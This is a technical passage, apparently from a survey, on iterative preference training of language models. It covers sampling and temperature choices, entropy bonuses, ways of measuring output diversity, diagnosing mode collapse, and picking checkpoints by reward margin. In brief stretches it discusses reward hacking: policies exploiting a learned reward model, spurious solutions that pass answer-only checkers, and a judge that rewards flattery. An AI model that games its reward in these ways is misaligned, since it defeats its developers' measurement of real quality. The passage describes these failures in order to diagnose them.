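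Ko and colleagues tested a single round of training on a fixed dataset, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that navigated simple worlds, solved rule-based puzzles and shopped online. Their method combined success and variety better than the other methods they compared, including DPO and two versions of DivPO. Collecting the data takes a lot of compute, because a 122-billion-parameter model has to return to intermediate points in successful attempts, try other actions and play each one to the end. Whether the benefit lasts over many rounds is untested.

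### Sampling more answers

Sampling more answers per prompt gives any selection rule a wider choice of pairs. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the maths problems in each batch because the answers to each were all right or all wrong.

They also found that the answers need not all come from the newest model. On general instructions, DPO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 83.1% when the newest model wrote every batch, 81.6% when they updated the generating model only every ten steps, and 53.2% when the initial model wrote all the answers. Updating the generating model less often can therefore save effort, and some of that effort can go into larger groups.

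In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that larger groups of attempts brought little improvement on maths problems. They ran four rounds of DPO with 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, with the number of pairs and the relative processing time for Llama.

| Attempts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Pairs (Llama) | Time (Llama) |
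|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 | | |
| 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 5,246 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 9,692 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 13,224 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 16,241 | 4.0 |

Llama took five times as long with 16 attempts as with 2, and its score fell by a point. Qwen3-4B gained about a point. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved steadily from 33.7 to 36.3 in one setting, so extra attempts can help a weak policy. Tsai and colleagues varied the number of policy answers from one to seven and found no trend on general instructions, although the number of selected pairs grew tenfold.

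#### Spurious winners

Rao and colleagues blame solutions that reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. An automatic checker that compares only final answers accepts them. If the policy solves a problem with probability $a$ and the checker accepts a wrong solution with probability $\epsilon$, the share of accepted solutions that are spurious is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,\epsilon}{a + (1-a)\,\epsilon}.$$

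With $\epsilon = 2\%$, this share is 2% on a problem the policy solves half the time and 49% on one it solves 2% of the time. Larger groups bring in more of the hardest problems, because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare accepted solution.

Human checks showed the same pattern. When a problem took two attempts to produce both an accepted and a failed solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were spurious. The share was 35% for problems that took three or four attempts and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models used as checkers found far fewer errors, at 24% and 13% of accepted solutions in the five-to-eight group.

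It is less clear that these errors caused the lower scores. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama on exactly 5,000 pairs at each group size, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% at every size. In another test, they replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". With 16 attempts, the loop found a solution matching the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for two attempts. Yet after four rounds, the policy trained with 16 attempts still scored higher, at 19.1% compared with 12.7% for the one trained with two.

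The danger also comes from a problem's difficulty, not directly from the number of attempts, because extra attempts at a problem the policy often solves add few spurious winners. A script could therefore sample many solutions per problem and drop the problems where only one or two pass, although this would also remove genuine solutions to the hardest problems.

#### Correcting failures instead

Rao and colleagues propose PACE, which uses less compute. The policy makes two attempts. If one is right and one is wrong, they form a normal pair. If both are wrong, the policy is given a failed attempt and the correct final answer, and writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer and checks whether the policy can derive it from the remaining reasoning. Corrections that pass become chosen responses, with the failed attempts as their rejected partners.

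PACE scored 22.2 on Llama, 57.5 on Qwen3-4B and 57.6 on Qwen3-8B. These scores are about the same as or slightly better than those with 16 attempts, and PACE took about a fifth of the processing time. On Llama, it scored only half a point higher than two plain attempts, and scores varied by about that much. But over the four rounds, Llama's score rose from 19.8 to 22.2 with PACE, while it fell from 21.5 to 20.7 with 16 attempts.

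The chosen and rejected responses in PACE's pairs have an average text similarity of about 0.95, so the method works without making their wording very different. A correction can share most of its text with the failed attempt and still be informative, because the difference between them is the mistake. Replacing the failed attempts with random wrong answers lowered Llama's score by 2.4 points. However, PACE needs a known correct answer, which tasks like naming a bakery don't have.

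#### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, can also produce more varied answers from the same number of samples. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 0.7 for three rounds. Improvement had almost stopped by then, so they used 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the sixth. Their 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 48.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.0% for a similar project that used iterative DPO on far more problems. They suspect that the temperature schedule helped, but they did not run the same training without it. The six rounds took about a day on four A800 GPUs.

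Raising the sampling temperature only flattens the distribution the policy already has. If one bakery name has a probability of 0.91 and nine others have 0.01 each, a temperature of 1.2 applied to whole answers raises the combined share of the nine from 9% to 17%. The increase would be the same if those nine names were bad, so sampling at a higher temperature requires a judge that can reliably reject the worse answers.

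### Rewarding variety directly

Online reinforcement learning can include variety in the training objective. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a method that rewards diversity and quality together. On competition maths, DARLING beat GRPO on a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With 128 attempts, where one correct solution is enough, the advantage grew to 7.6 and 10.2 points. The larger gains with many attempts suggest that the trained models covered a wider range of useful approaches, and the single-attempt results show no loss of quality.

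An entropy bonus is simpler and pays the policy for spreading its probability. In a loop that resets its reference, each round then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) + \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The optimum is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\, e^{\,r(y)/(\beta+\lambda)}.$$

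The exponent on $\pi_t$ is now below 1, so each round shrinks the log-odds carried over from the previous one. Over many rounds, the log-odds between two answers settle at their reward difference divided by $\lambda$, whatever the value of $\beta$. For the three bakery names with rewards of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95, the top name's probability settles at 41% with a bonus of $\lambda = 0.1$ and 88% with $\lambda = 0.01$. Without a bonus, it approaches 100%.

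However, an entropy bonus rewards variety among bad answers as much as variety among good ones. If ten good answers have a reward of 1 and a million bad ones have a reward of 0, then at $\lambda = 0.1$ each good answer is about 22,000 times as likely as each bad one, but the bad answers together still get 82% of the probability. A weaker bonus avoids this, but it lets small differences in score between good answers cause larger differences in their probabilities. DARLING and DivPO avoid the problem by considering quality and variety together.

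*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also argues that an entropy bonus is not enough, citing earlier work in which policies trained with one still became confident in an inferior solution. It extends GRPO with distribution matching, which trains the policy towards a spread of solutions instead of only towards a higher average reward.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends monitoring and controlling entropy throughout training, after finding that runs with lower entropy performed worse. Its two entropy-preserving methods, REPO and ADAPO, did best when training used answers from an older version of the policy, and left the model better able to learn further tasks. But the paper's headline scores on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, came from numerical fixes alone, so those scores are not evidence for the entropy controls.

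These entropy methods apply to policy-gradient training, which can estimate entropy from the answers it samples. The standard DPO loss contains only the probabilities of two answers, so a DPO loop has to encourage variety another way, for instance by adding a diversity score to the judge's score before forming the pairs.

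## Telling mode collapse from other causes of a changing margin

A falling margin does not show which remedy a training run needs. More varied sampling may help if the policy repeats itself, but it does little if the judge gives every good answer full marks. If the margin fell only because the reference model changed, no remedy is needed. To find the cause, developers need several other measurements, most of which a script can compute from answers already sampled.

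### Measurements for each round

The readings can be compared between rounds only if the prompts, the sampling settings and the number of answers stay the same. A workable sample is 200 fixed prompts with $K = 16$ fresh answers each, plus a fixed set of 1,000 held-out preference pairs. In the table, $r_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, $e_i$ is the answer's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1), $n_c$ is the number of times text $c$ appears, and $\pi_0$ is the model before the first round.

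| Measurement | Formula | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Score spread | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}$ | 16 answers per prompt |
| Score gap | average of $\lvert r_i-r_j\rvert$ over all pairs | the same 16, which form 120 pairs |
| Tie rate | share of pairs with $r_i=r_j$ | the same pairs |
| Duplicate rate | $\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)$ | the same pairs |
| Distinct n-grams | different word sequences of length $n$, divided by all such sequences | the same 16, cut to equal length |
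| Embedding similarity | $\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} e_i\cdot e_j$ | 16 per prompt, or about 50 to judge a single prompt |
| Entropy | $-\frac1K\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ | 16 per prompt, at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded |
| Log-probability of chosen responses, per token | $\frac{1}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | 1,000 fixed pairs |
| Implicit margin, fixed reference | $\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$ | 1,000 fixed pairs, and fresh pairs separately |

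Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of the spread of scores for one prompt. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimate has a standard error of about 18%, but averaging over 200 prompts reduces this to about 1.3%. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

The score gap here covers all pairs, because a rule that pairs the best answer with the worst can keep the gap wide after most answers have become alike. The duplicate rate estimates the chance that two samples match. Its inverse is roughly the number of answers the model regularly gives, so two equally common answers would produce a rate of 50%. The script should ignore case and punctuation when it compares texts.

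The log-probability of fixed chosen responses reveals likelihood displacement, in which good responses lose probability while the loss falls. It is also a rough substitute for recall when no full list of good answers exists. If a policy stops writing most good bakery names, the good names in the fixed pairs become less likely, even if the policy still ranks them above the bad ones.

### What measures of variety miss

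Some common measures score each text on its own, so they cannot detect repetition between texts. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a benchmark for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text gradually instead of writing it word by word. One selected passage copied 512 times scored better than 512 real texts on both of the field's usual measures. Perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another model to predict, fell from 15.14 for the real texts to 6.43, and the entropy of the words within each text rose from 5.44 to 5.74.

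Counting exact duplicates would catch this case but miss near-duplicates. When only the names and numbers in a single article were changed, all 512 versions were different, although they shared 986 of their 1,024 tokens.

Counts of distinct word sequences can rise even as a model's answers become more similar. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models, with 16 answers per prompt and about 500 prompts for most tasks. In one version trained to reason step by step, the length-corrected score for distinct word sequences in story writing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures like the 0.6 used here, so part of the rise may reflect less repetition within each story.

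Labelling answers by kind can reveal collapse even when their wording varies. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a language model to label each story's genre, setting, main character and five other features, then averages the entropy of the labels. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies AI agents that repeatedly edit code. It treats varied edits with low entropy over the kinds of change as the sign of collapse, meaning that the agent changes different lines but keeps trying the same sort of idea. For bakery names, such labels might separate puns from place names.

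#### Average similarity and the number of kinds

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures of diversity, of which the average embedding distance is the most commonly used. It tested how sensitive each measure is to the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly items are spread over them, and how far apart the categories are. Several measures did better than the average distance on all three, and graph entropy did best overall. The tests used sets of 10,000 items, so the ranking may differ for 16 answers.

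Average embedding distance can make a policy with fewer kinds of answer look more varied. Suppose one policy writes two kinds of answer with a similarity of 0, and another writes ten kinds with a similarity of 0.5 to one another. If each policy uses its kinds equally often, the average distance (one minus similarity) is 0.50 for the first policy and 0.45 for the second.

The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues also report, gives the opposite ranking. It is

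$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between answers, divided by $K$. It can be read as an effective number of different answers, and it gives 2.0 for the first policy and 5.3 for the second. Across the Olmo 3 tasks, it fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 after all training stages.

Much of that loss can happen before preference training begins. In the reasoning version, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's embedding diversity, and DPO removed another 4%. In a version trained to answer directly, fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23%. A loop therefore needs a diversity measurement from its own starting model. Without one, researchers may attribute existing narrowness to the preference pairs.

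#### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A policy also becomes less varied when it stops making mistakes, which is usually the purpose of training. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from mode collapse by measuring embedding distance among all answers and among correct ones only. The share of the diversity loss that remained among correct answers was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on maths problems, and less than 10% on one of the coding tests.

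Counting distinct correct solutions does not separate mode collapse from improved accuracy. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out that the count rises when a policy is right more often. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four solutions. After training, it is right 95% of the time, but 90% of its correct answers use one solution and 10% use another. The expected number of distinct correct solutions in eight attempts rises from 1.35 to 1.55, even though the policy no longer uses two of the four solutions.

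They propose instead the chance that two correct answers use different solutions,

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. In the example it falls from 75% to 18%. For open-ended prompts, a script could apply the same formula to answers that score above a threshold, using labels in place of solutions.

ModeBench is a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, which a program can check and tell apart. Seven leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 99.1% of the questions at the first three difficulty levels correctly, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time. For a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters, that figure was 57%, though it answered only 27% of its questions. These comparisons don't show which stage of training made the leading models' answers less varied. In the same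 study's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons.

#### Rare answers and missing ones

GPT-5.6 Sol missed most known solutions even when d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 512 answers per question. On programming puzzles with several hundred valid outputs on average, it found between one and four. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from about 1.1 million poems by 16 open-weight models. Common requests often produced repetitive poems, but very large samples also contained novel ones, and poems for unusual prompts approached the variety of human writing. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the tasks and sample sizes differ.

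An answer can be effectively missing from a training loop long before its probability reaches zero. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000. A group of 16 is therefore a fair test of what the next round's pairs will contain, but it can easily miss answers the policy could still write.

Token-level entropy avoids part of this problem because it uses the model's probabilities directly. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) reports lower entropy over the five most likely next tokens for Llama-2's chat version than for its base version. Using only five tokens can mislead unless the script rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Without rescaling, five tokens at 1% each give 0.33 bits, while one at 90% and four at 2.5% each give 0.67, even though the first distribution is far more spread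 out.

### Why averages over prompts hide collapse

A policy can collapse on some prompts while the average similarity of its answers barely changes. A mean of 0.8 could describe a policy that gives moderately similar answers on every prompt, or one that repeats itself on half its prompts and varies on the others. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) therefore report in *Artificial Hivemind* how many prompts fall into each band of similarity. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from 25 models. The average similarity within a prompt was above 0.9 in 44% of cases and above 0.8 in 79%, with the rest spread over lower bands.

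Pooling the answers to all prompts before measuring variety can hide collapse. If a policy always gives the same name for each of 200 businesses, and those names differ from one another, the pooled list still contains 200 different names. Pooling is safe when every output answers the same request. For example, *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used a test that asks for unrelated words and found that each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average.

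Margins have the same problem. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness with the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the average margin on the helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during the second stage, while accuracy on those pairs fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. In another run, they sorted pairs by how confidently the model ranked them after the first stage. During the second stage, the per-token log-probability margin grew by 1.03 in the most confident quarter and by 0.02 in the least confident quarter.

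A log should include the share of prompts with a duplicate rate above, say, 50%, and separate readings for different kinds of prompt. Separate readings are especially important for entropy, because long answers have far more of it than short ones and dominate the average.

### Accurate ranking, broken text

Li and colleagues' experiments in *ECHO* are the clearest evidence that a model can collapse and still rank responses accurately. The Llama-2 model that ended up repeating "textt" ranked the best of four responses first on 99.5% of unseen lists, but 96% of the texts it wrote were degenerate. Of the 14 base models that collapsed, 12 repeated a single token and two repeated forms of one word, such as "crash".

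The shared shift in the model's hidden vectors barely affects a ranking loss, but it harms the model by changing the scores of individual tokens. At each position, the model computes a hidden vector $h$ and scores every possible next token $v$ by the inner product $w_v\cdot h$, where $w_v$ is the token's vector. Training added nearly the same vector $b$ to $h$ at every position and for every prompt, so each token's score changed by about $w_v\cdot b$ everywhere.

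Suppose an ordinary word initially scores 17 points higher than "textt", which makes the word about 24 million times as likely. If the shift raises "textt" by 20 points relative to that word, "textt" becomes 20 times as likely as the word, whatever the prompt. When Li and colleagues subtracted half of the shift's effect on the token scores, the share of degenerate texts on 60 test prompts fell from 100% to zero.

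This failure differs from settling on a few good answers. A policy that always suggests "Tide and Rye" still answers the question and would suggest something else for a bookshop, whereas the broken model writes the same useless token for both. An iterative loop would probably reveal the problem, because its judge scores fresh text every round. Li and colleagues trained on fixed data, so the model's own output was never checked during training.

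#### Ranking accuracy and an outside judge

In a separate set of 17 runs, all with Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse text. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with how often an outside reward model scored the trained model's text above the base model's, and −0.79 when a second reward model was used. Four of the runs show the pattern. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference model.

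| Training | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 64% | 66% |
| Ranking by log-probability per token | 68% | 25% |
| SimPO on all weights, three times as long | 76% | 7% |

Much of this correlation comes from differences between loss functions, so it does not show that raising accuracy in an ordinary DPO run makes the text worse. But the same trade-off appeared within one SimPO recipe, which started from a model that could already follow instructions. Tripling the amount of training raised accuracy from 67% to 75%, but the share of the trained model's texts that the reward model scored above the starting model's fell from 63% to 34%.

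#### Detecting broken text

Repetition counts caught the "textt" run but missed other forms of damage. Some models cycled through related words, some broke down only after finishing the answer, and some SimPO models wrote strings of unrelated words. Li and colleagues found many of these failures by measuring how probable the new texts were under the starting model. Loops tend to be unusually probable and strings of unrelated words unusually improbable, so a large change in either direction is a reason to read some samples.

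The shift itself may give earlier warning. In seven of nine base models with regular snapshots, the token that later took over was already among the eight tokens that the shift raised most, up to 1,200 steps beforehand. Li and colleagues identified this signal only after the runs had finished, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms it would produce during training.

### Six causes and their readings

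The following patterns come from how the measurements are defined and how each failure works. They are a guide to what to check, and more than one cause can be present at once.

| Cause | Judge's scores | Variety of answers | Implicit margin | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | High, small spread, many ties | Duplicates and similarity rise, entropy falls | Falls on fresh pairs, can hold on old ones | Few kinds of answer remain among the good ones |
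| Judge at the top of its scale | Near the maximum, many ties | Little change | Falls on fresh pairs, holds on old ones | A stricter judge still separates the tied answers |
| Exploitation of the reward model | Rise | May rise or fall | May rise or fall | Scores from people or an independent judge fall |
| Pairs already learned | Gap stays wide | Little change | Large, with the loss near zero | The DPO weight $1-\sigma(m)$ is tiny on most training pairs |
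| Reset reference | No change at the reset | No change at the reset | Logged margin drops to zero between rounds | The drop disappears with the original reference |
| Broken generation | Usually fall | Loops, one text for many prompts, or unrelated words | Can keep rising on old pairs | Samples read badly and look abnormal to the starting model |

It makes sense to check the reference first, because this takes almost no effort. Reading 20 or 30 samples will expose most broken text. After that, the duplicate rate, embedding similarity and entropy help distinguish a narrow policy from a lenient judge, because a judge that is already giving top scores will tie answers that are plainly different.

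Reward model exploitation is harder to detect, since the loss and the reward can both look normal throughout. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, uses the title phrase for failures in which every metric being tracked stays within its normal range, and mode collapse can be one of these failures. Bajaj cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of outputs fell 6.5-fold.

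The only remedy is a measurement from outside the loop, and a second language model may not be independent enough. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about the answers. A small set of human ratings, repeated every few rounds, would reveal a bias that both judges share.

Comparing a policy with other models can also mislead. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, reports agreement between models separately from a model's agreement with itself. Only a model's agreement with itself makes the answers in a fresh pair alike. Agreement between models matters when the loop takes answers from a teacher model, which may give the same name the policy does.

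### An invented run

Suppose a team trains a policy for six rounds and resets the reference each round. The team tests the policy on 100 prompts for business names and 100 for advice. The judge gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and a second judge, not used in training, scores from 0 to 100.

| Reading | All prompts, round 2 | All prompts, round 6 | Names, round 6 | Advice, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
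| Judge's average score | 7.0 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Second judge's average score | 61 | 76 | 74 | 78 |
| Score spread | 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Score gap | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Tie rate | 22% | 70% | 82% | 58% |
| Duplicate rate | 2% | 41% | 81% | 0% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Entropy | 46 | 43 | 0.6 | 85 |
| Log-probability of fixed chosen responses, per token | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.5 | −1.1 |
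| Margin on fixed pairs, original reference | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The logged margin fell from 0.31 at the end of round 5 to zero at the start of round 6. The margin on fixed pairs, measured against the original reference, has grown since round 2, so the drop comes from resetting the reference. The training pairs are not exhausted either, because the DPO weight is still 0.42 at a margin of 0.31.

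The reset cannot explain why the score gap shrank from 1.5 to 0.30, since the gap doesn't depend on the reference. Both judges' averages rose and the samples read normally, so broken text is unlikely and there is no sign of exploitation. The remaining explanations are mode collapse and a judge at the top of its scale. The averages seem to support different explanations, since duplicates rose from 2% to 41% but entropy fell by only 7%.

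Splitting the prompts by type shows mode collapse on the naming prompts. Their duplicate rate has risen from 4% in round 2 to 81% now, and their entropy has fallen from 4.0 to 0.6. The policy gives its most common name nine times in ten. The good names in the fixed pairs have also become much less likely, although the policy still ranks them above the bad ones. The average entropy hid the collapse because the advice answers are much longer.

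The advice answers have hardly narrowed. None are duplicates, their similarity has risen from 0.70 in round 2 to 0.71, and their entropy has fallen from 88 to 85. But the judge now gives 70% of them a ten and the rest a nine. The second judge's scores still have a spread of 9 points, compared with 11 in round 2, so the first judge's scores are too close to the top of its scale to separate answers that still differ in quality. The team needs a stricter judge for the advice prompts and a way to reward rarer good answers for the names.

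## Choosing the checkpoint with the largest margin

A team that discovers mode collapse late in a run can go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training. It needs a rule for choosing one, because the final checkpoint and the one with the highest reward may both have collapsed. Cha and Cho kept the checkpoint with the largest reward margin on fresh pairs. This takes almost no extra work, since the training script already logs the margin. But the margin is largest when good and bad answers are both common, so the rule can select a policy that still has a lot of room to improve.

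### The rule and its PPO counterpart

Cha and Cho ran training for all 2,000 rounds, then went back to the round with the largest margin. They describe it as the point where the policy best distinguishes preferred from dispreferred answers, just before mode collapse begins.

PPO trains without preference pairs, so for PPO they used the spread of rewards instead of the margin. They chose a checkpoint where the mean reward was high and the standard deviation of the reward had not yet dropped sharply. The drop came when the model began to repeat itself.

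The PPO rule requires more judgement because Cha and Cho set no threshold for a high mean or a sharp drop. It may also choose later checkpoints. In the two-score example, where the judge gives 1 to a good answer and 0 to any other, the standard deviation and the average score gap both peak when half the answers are good. When 90% are good, the standard deviation is still 60% of its peak, but the score gap is only 36% of its peak. Because the standard deviation falls more slowly, waiting for it to drop clearly would tend to give a better policy.

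Cha and Cho used both rules to pick models for an experiment on whether to align a model before or after distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it). They did not compare either rule with an alternative.

### The rule as a procedure

A team could apply the margin rule as follows:

1. Before training, fix the prompts, the number of answers per prompt, the sampling temperature and the way of forming pairs. Changing any of these can move the margin even if the policy stays the same.
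2. Every few rounds, save the policy and sample fresh answers to those prompts. Form pairs with the judge, and record the average implicit margin against the original reference before training on the pairs.
3. Smooth the curve by averaging neighbouring readings.
4. Stop when the smoothed margin has gone a set number of evaluations without a new high, and return to the checkpoint that set the last one.

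The margin has to be measured on fresh pairs because it may never peak on the training pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a GPT-2 Medium model trained repeatedly on the same 100 pairs. The average difference between chosen and rejected log-probabilities was 11.7 at the first epoch (one pass over the data), 54.0 at the 100th and 128.6 at the 1,000th. Choosing the largest margin on those pairs would have selected the last of these three checkpoints.

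Smoothing matters because the highest of many noisy readings may be highest only by chance. At the peak of the two-score example, the average implicit margin is 1.68. With 64 pairs, as in each of Cha and Cho's rounds, the margin's standard error is about 0.22. Averaging ten such readings reduces the standard error to 0.07.

The fourth step is known as patience-based early stopping. If $v_t$ is the reading at evaluation $t$ and $T$ is the patience, training stops the first time that

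$$v_{t-T} \ge \max_{t-T<j\le t} v_j.$$

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared this with letting a run finish and choosing afterwards, as Cha and Cho did. They trained classifiers on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. No criterion was best in every case, and some that worked well for choosing from a finished run did worse when they were also used to decide when to stop.

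Language models may behave differently, but a temporary dip could also trigger a patience rule too early when training them. In the earlier example with one hard and one easy prompt, the average score gap fell and then recovered, so a rule with short patience would have ended the run during the dip. It is safer to let at least one run finish before relying on the stopping rule.

### Where the peak falls

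In the two-score example, the average implicit margin is proportional to $t\,p(1-p)$, where $t$ is the total tilt and $p$ the share of good answers. Since $p$ grows at the rate $p(1-p)$, the margin peaks when

$$p = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2t}.$$

For a policy that starts with 1% good answers, $p$ is 60% at the peak. The rule would therefore keep a policy that gives a bad answer 40% of the time, even though a later checkpoint does so only 3% of the time.

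The number of answers sampled per prompt also changes which checkpoint the rule selects. The table shows the rule's selections for a single training run when only the way the script forms the measurement pairs varies.

| Pairs used to measure the margin | Tilt at the peak | Good answers at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 5.0 | 60% |
| Best and worst of 8 | 5.6 | 72% |
| Best and worst of 64 | 7.6 | 95% |

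Larger groups delay the peak because they still contain rare bad answers, so the stopping point depends as much on group size as on the policy.

With a mix of prompts, the choice of margin also matters. In the example with one hard and one easy prompt, the score gap is largest before training, so a rule that maximises it would select the untrained model. The implicit margin starts at zero and peaks at a tilt of about 5, when 60% of answers to the hard prompt and 99% of answers to the easy one are good. Cha and Cho probably used the implicit margin, which avoids selecting the untrained model but still stops early on the hard prompt.

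Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding runs would have had a similar problem. Benchmark win rates rose while the score gap shrank, so choosing the checkpoint with the largest gap would have meant keeping one of the weakest.

The rule also depends on how the judge scores answers. If the judge gave 1 to flattering answers and 0 to the rest, the curve would look the same, and the rule would select a policy that flatters 60% of the time. If a lenient judge gives full marks to every decent answer, the margin falls without collapse, and the rule rejects later checkpoints that may be better and more varied.

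### The case for stopping early

Stopping early may still be worth the lost reward if the judge is imperfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that optimising a policy against a learned reward model eventually makes the policy worse by the standard the reward model was meant to imitate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in DPO. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved away from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single epoch.

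*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that performance under DPO rose to an optimum that depended on the task, then fell with further training. A single checkpoint may therefore be too early for one task and too late for another.

Overshooting does more harm in a loop because the next round usually starts from the damaged policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter model, retraining the reward model each round and using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute partly to falling entropy. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was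 the most robust option, but it limits the possible gains from continued training.

Variety can also matter more than average quality. Someone who asks for ten bakery names and picks a favourite can ignore four bad ones, but has little use for ten copies of "Tide and Rye". The policy at the margin's peak may suit that person better than the final one. These are reasons to stop before the end of a run, but none of the evidence links the best stopping point to the largest margin.

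### An independent judge

The most direct alternative is to score each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts with a judge that was not used in training. This measures the quality of the answers, which the usual training metrics track poorly. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and Chittepu's team found no clear relationship between win rate and either pair accuracy or DPO loss.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested selection by validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out pairs. They trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They scored each selected combination on a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst. The combinations with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.62 for chat quality and 0.50 for fixed benchmarks such as maths and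 science questions. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest validation loss was the worst for chat.

The DPO loss depends only on implicit margins, so this is a warning about margins on fixed pairs. It is weaker evidence about Cha and Cho's rule, which uses fresh pairs and compares checkpoints from one run.

Mahadik and colleagues also had two language models judge the chat answers separately. The judges' rankings of nine combinations correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for every model with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that the smallest model's answers may have been too hard to tell apart. Cha and Cho's policies were even smaller, at 135 and 360 million parameters, so an independent language-model judge might not have ranked their checkpoints reliably.

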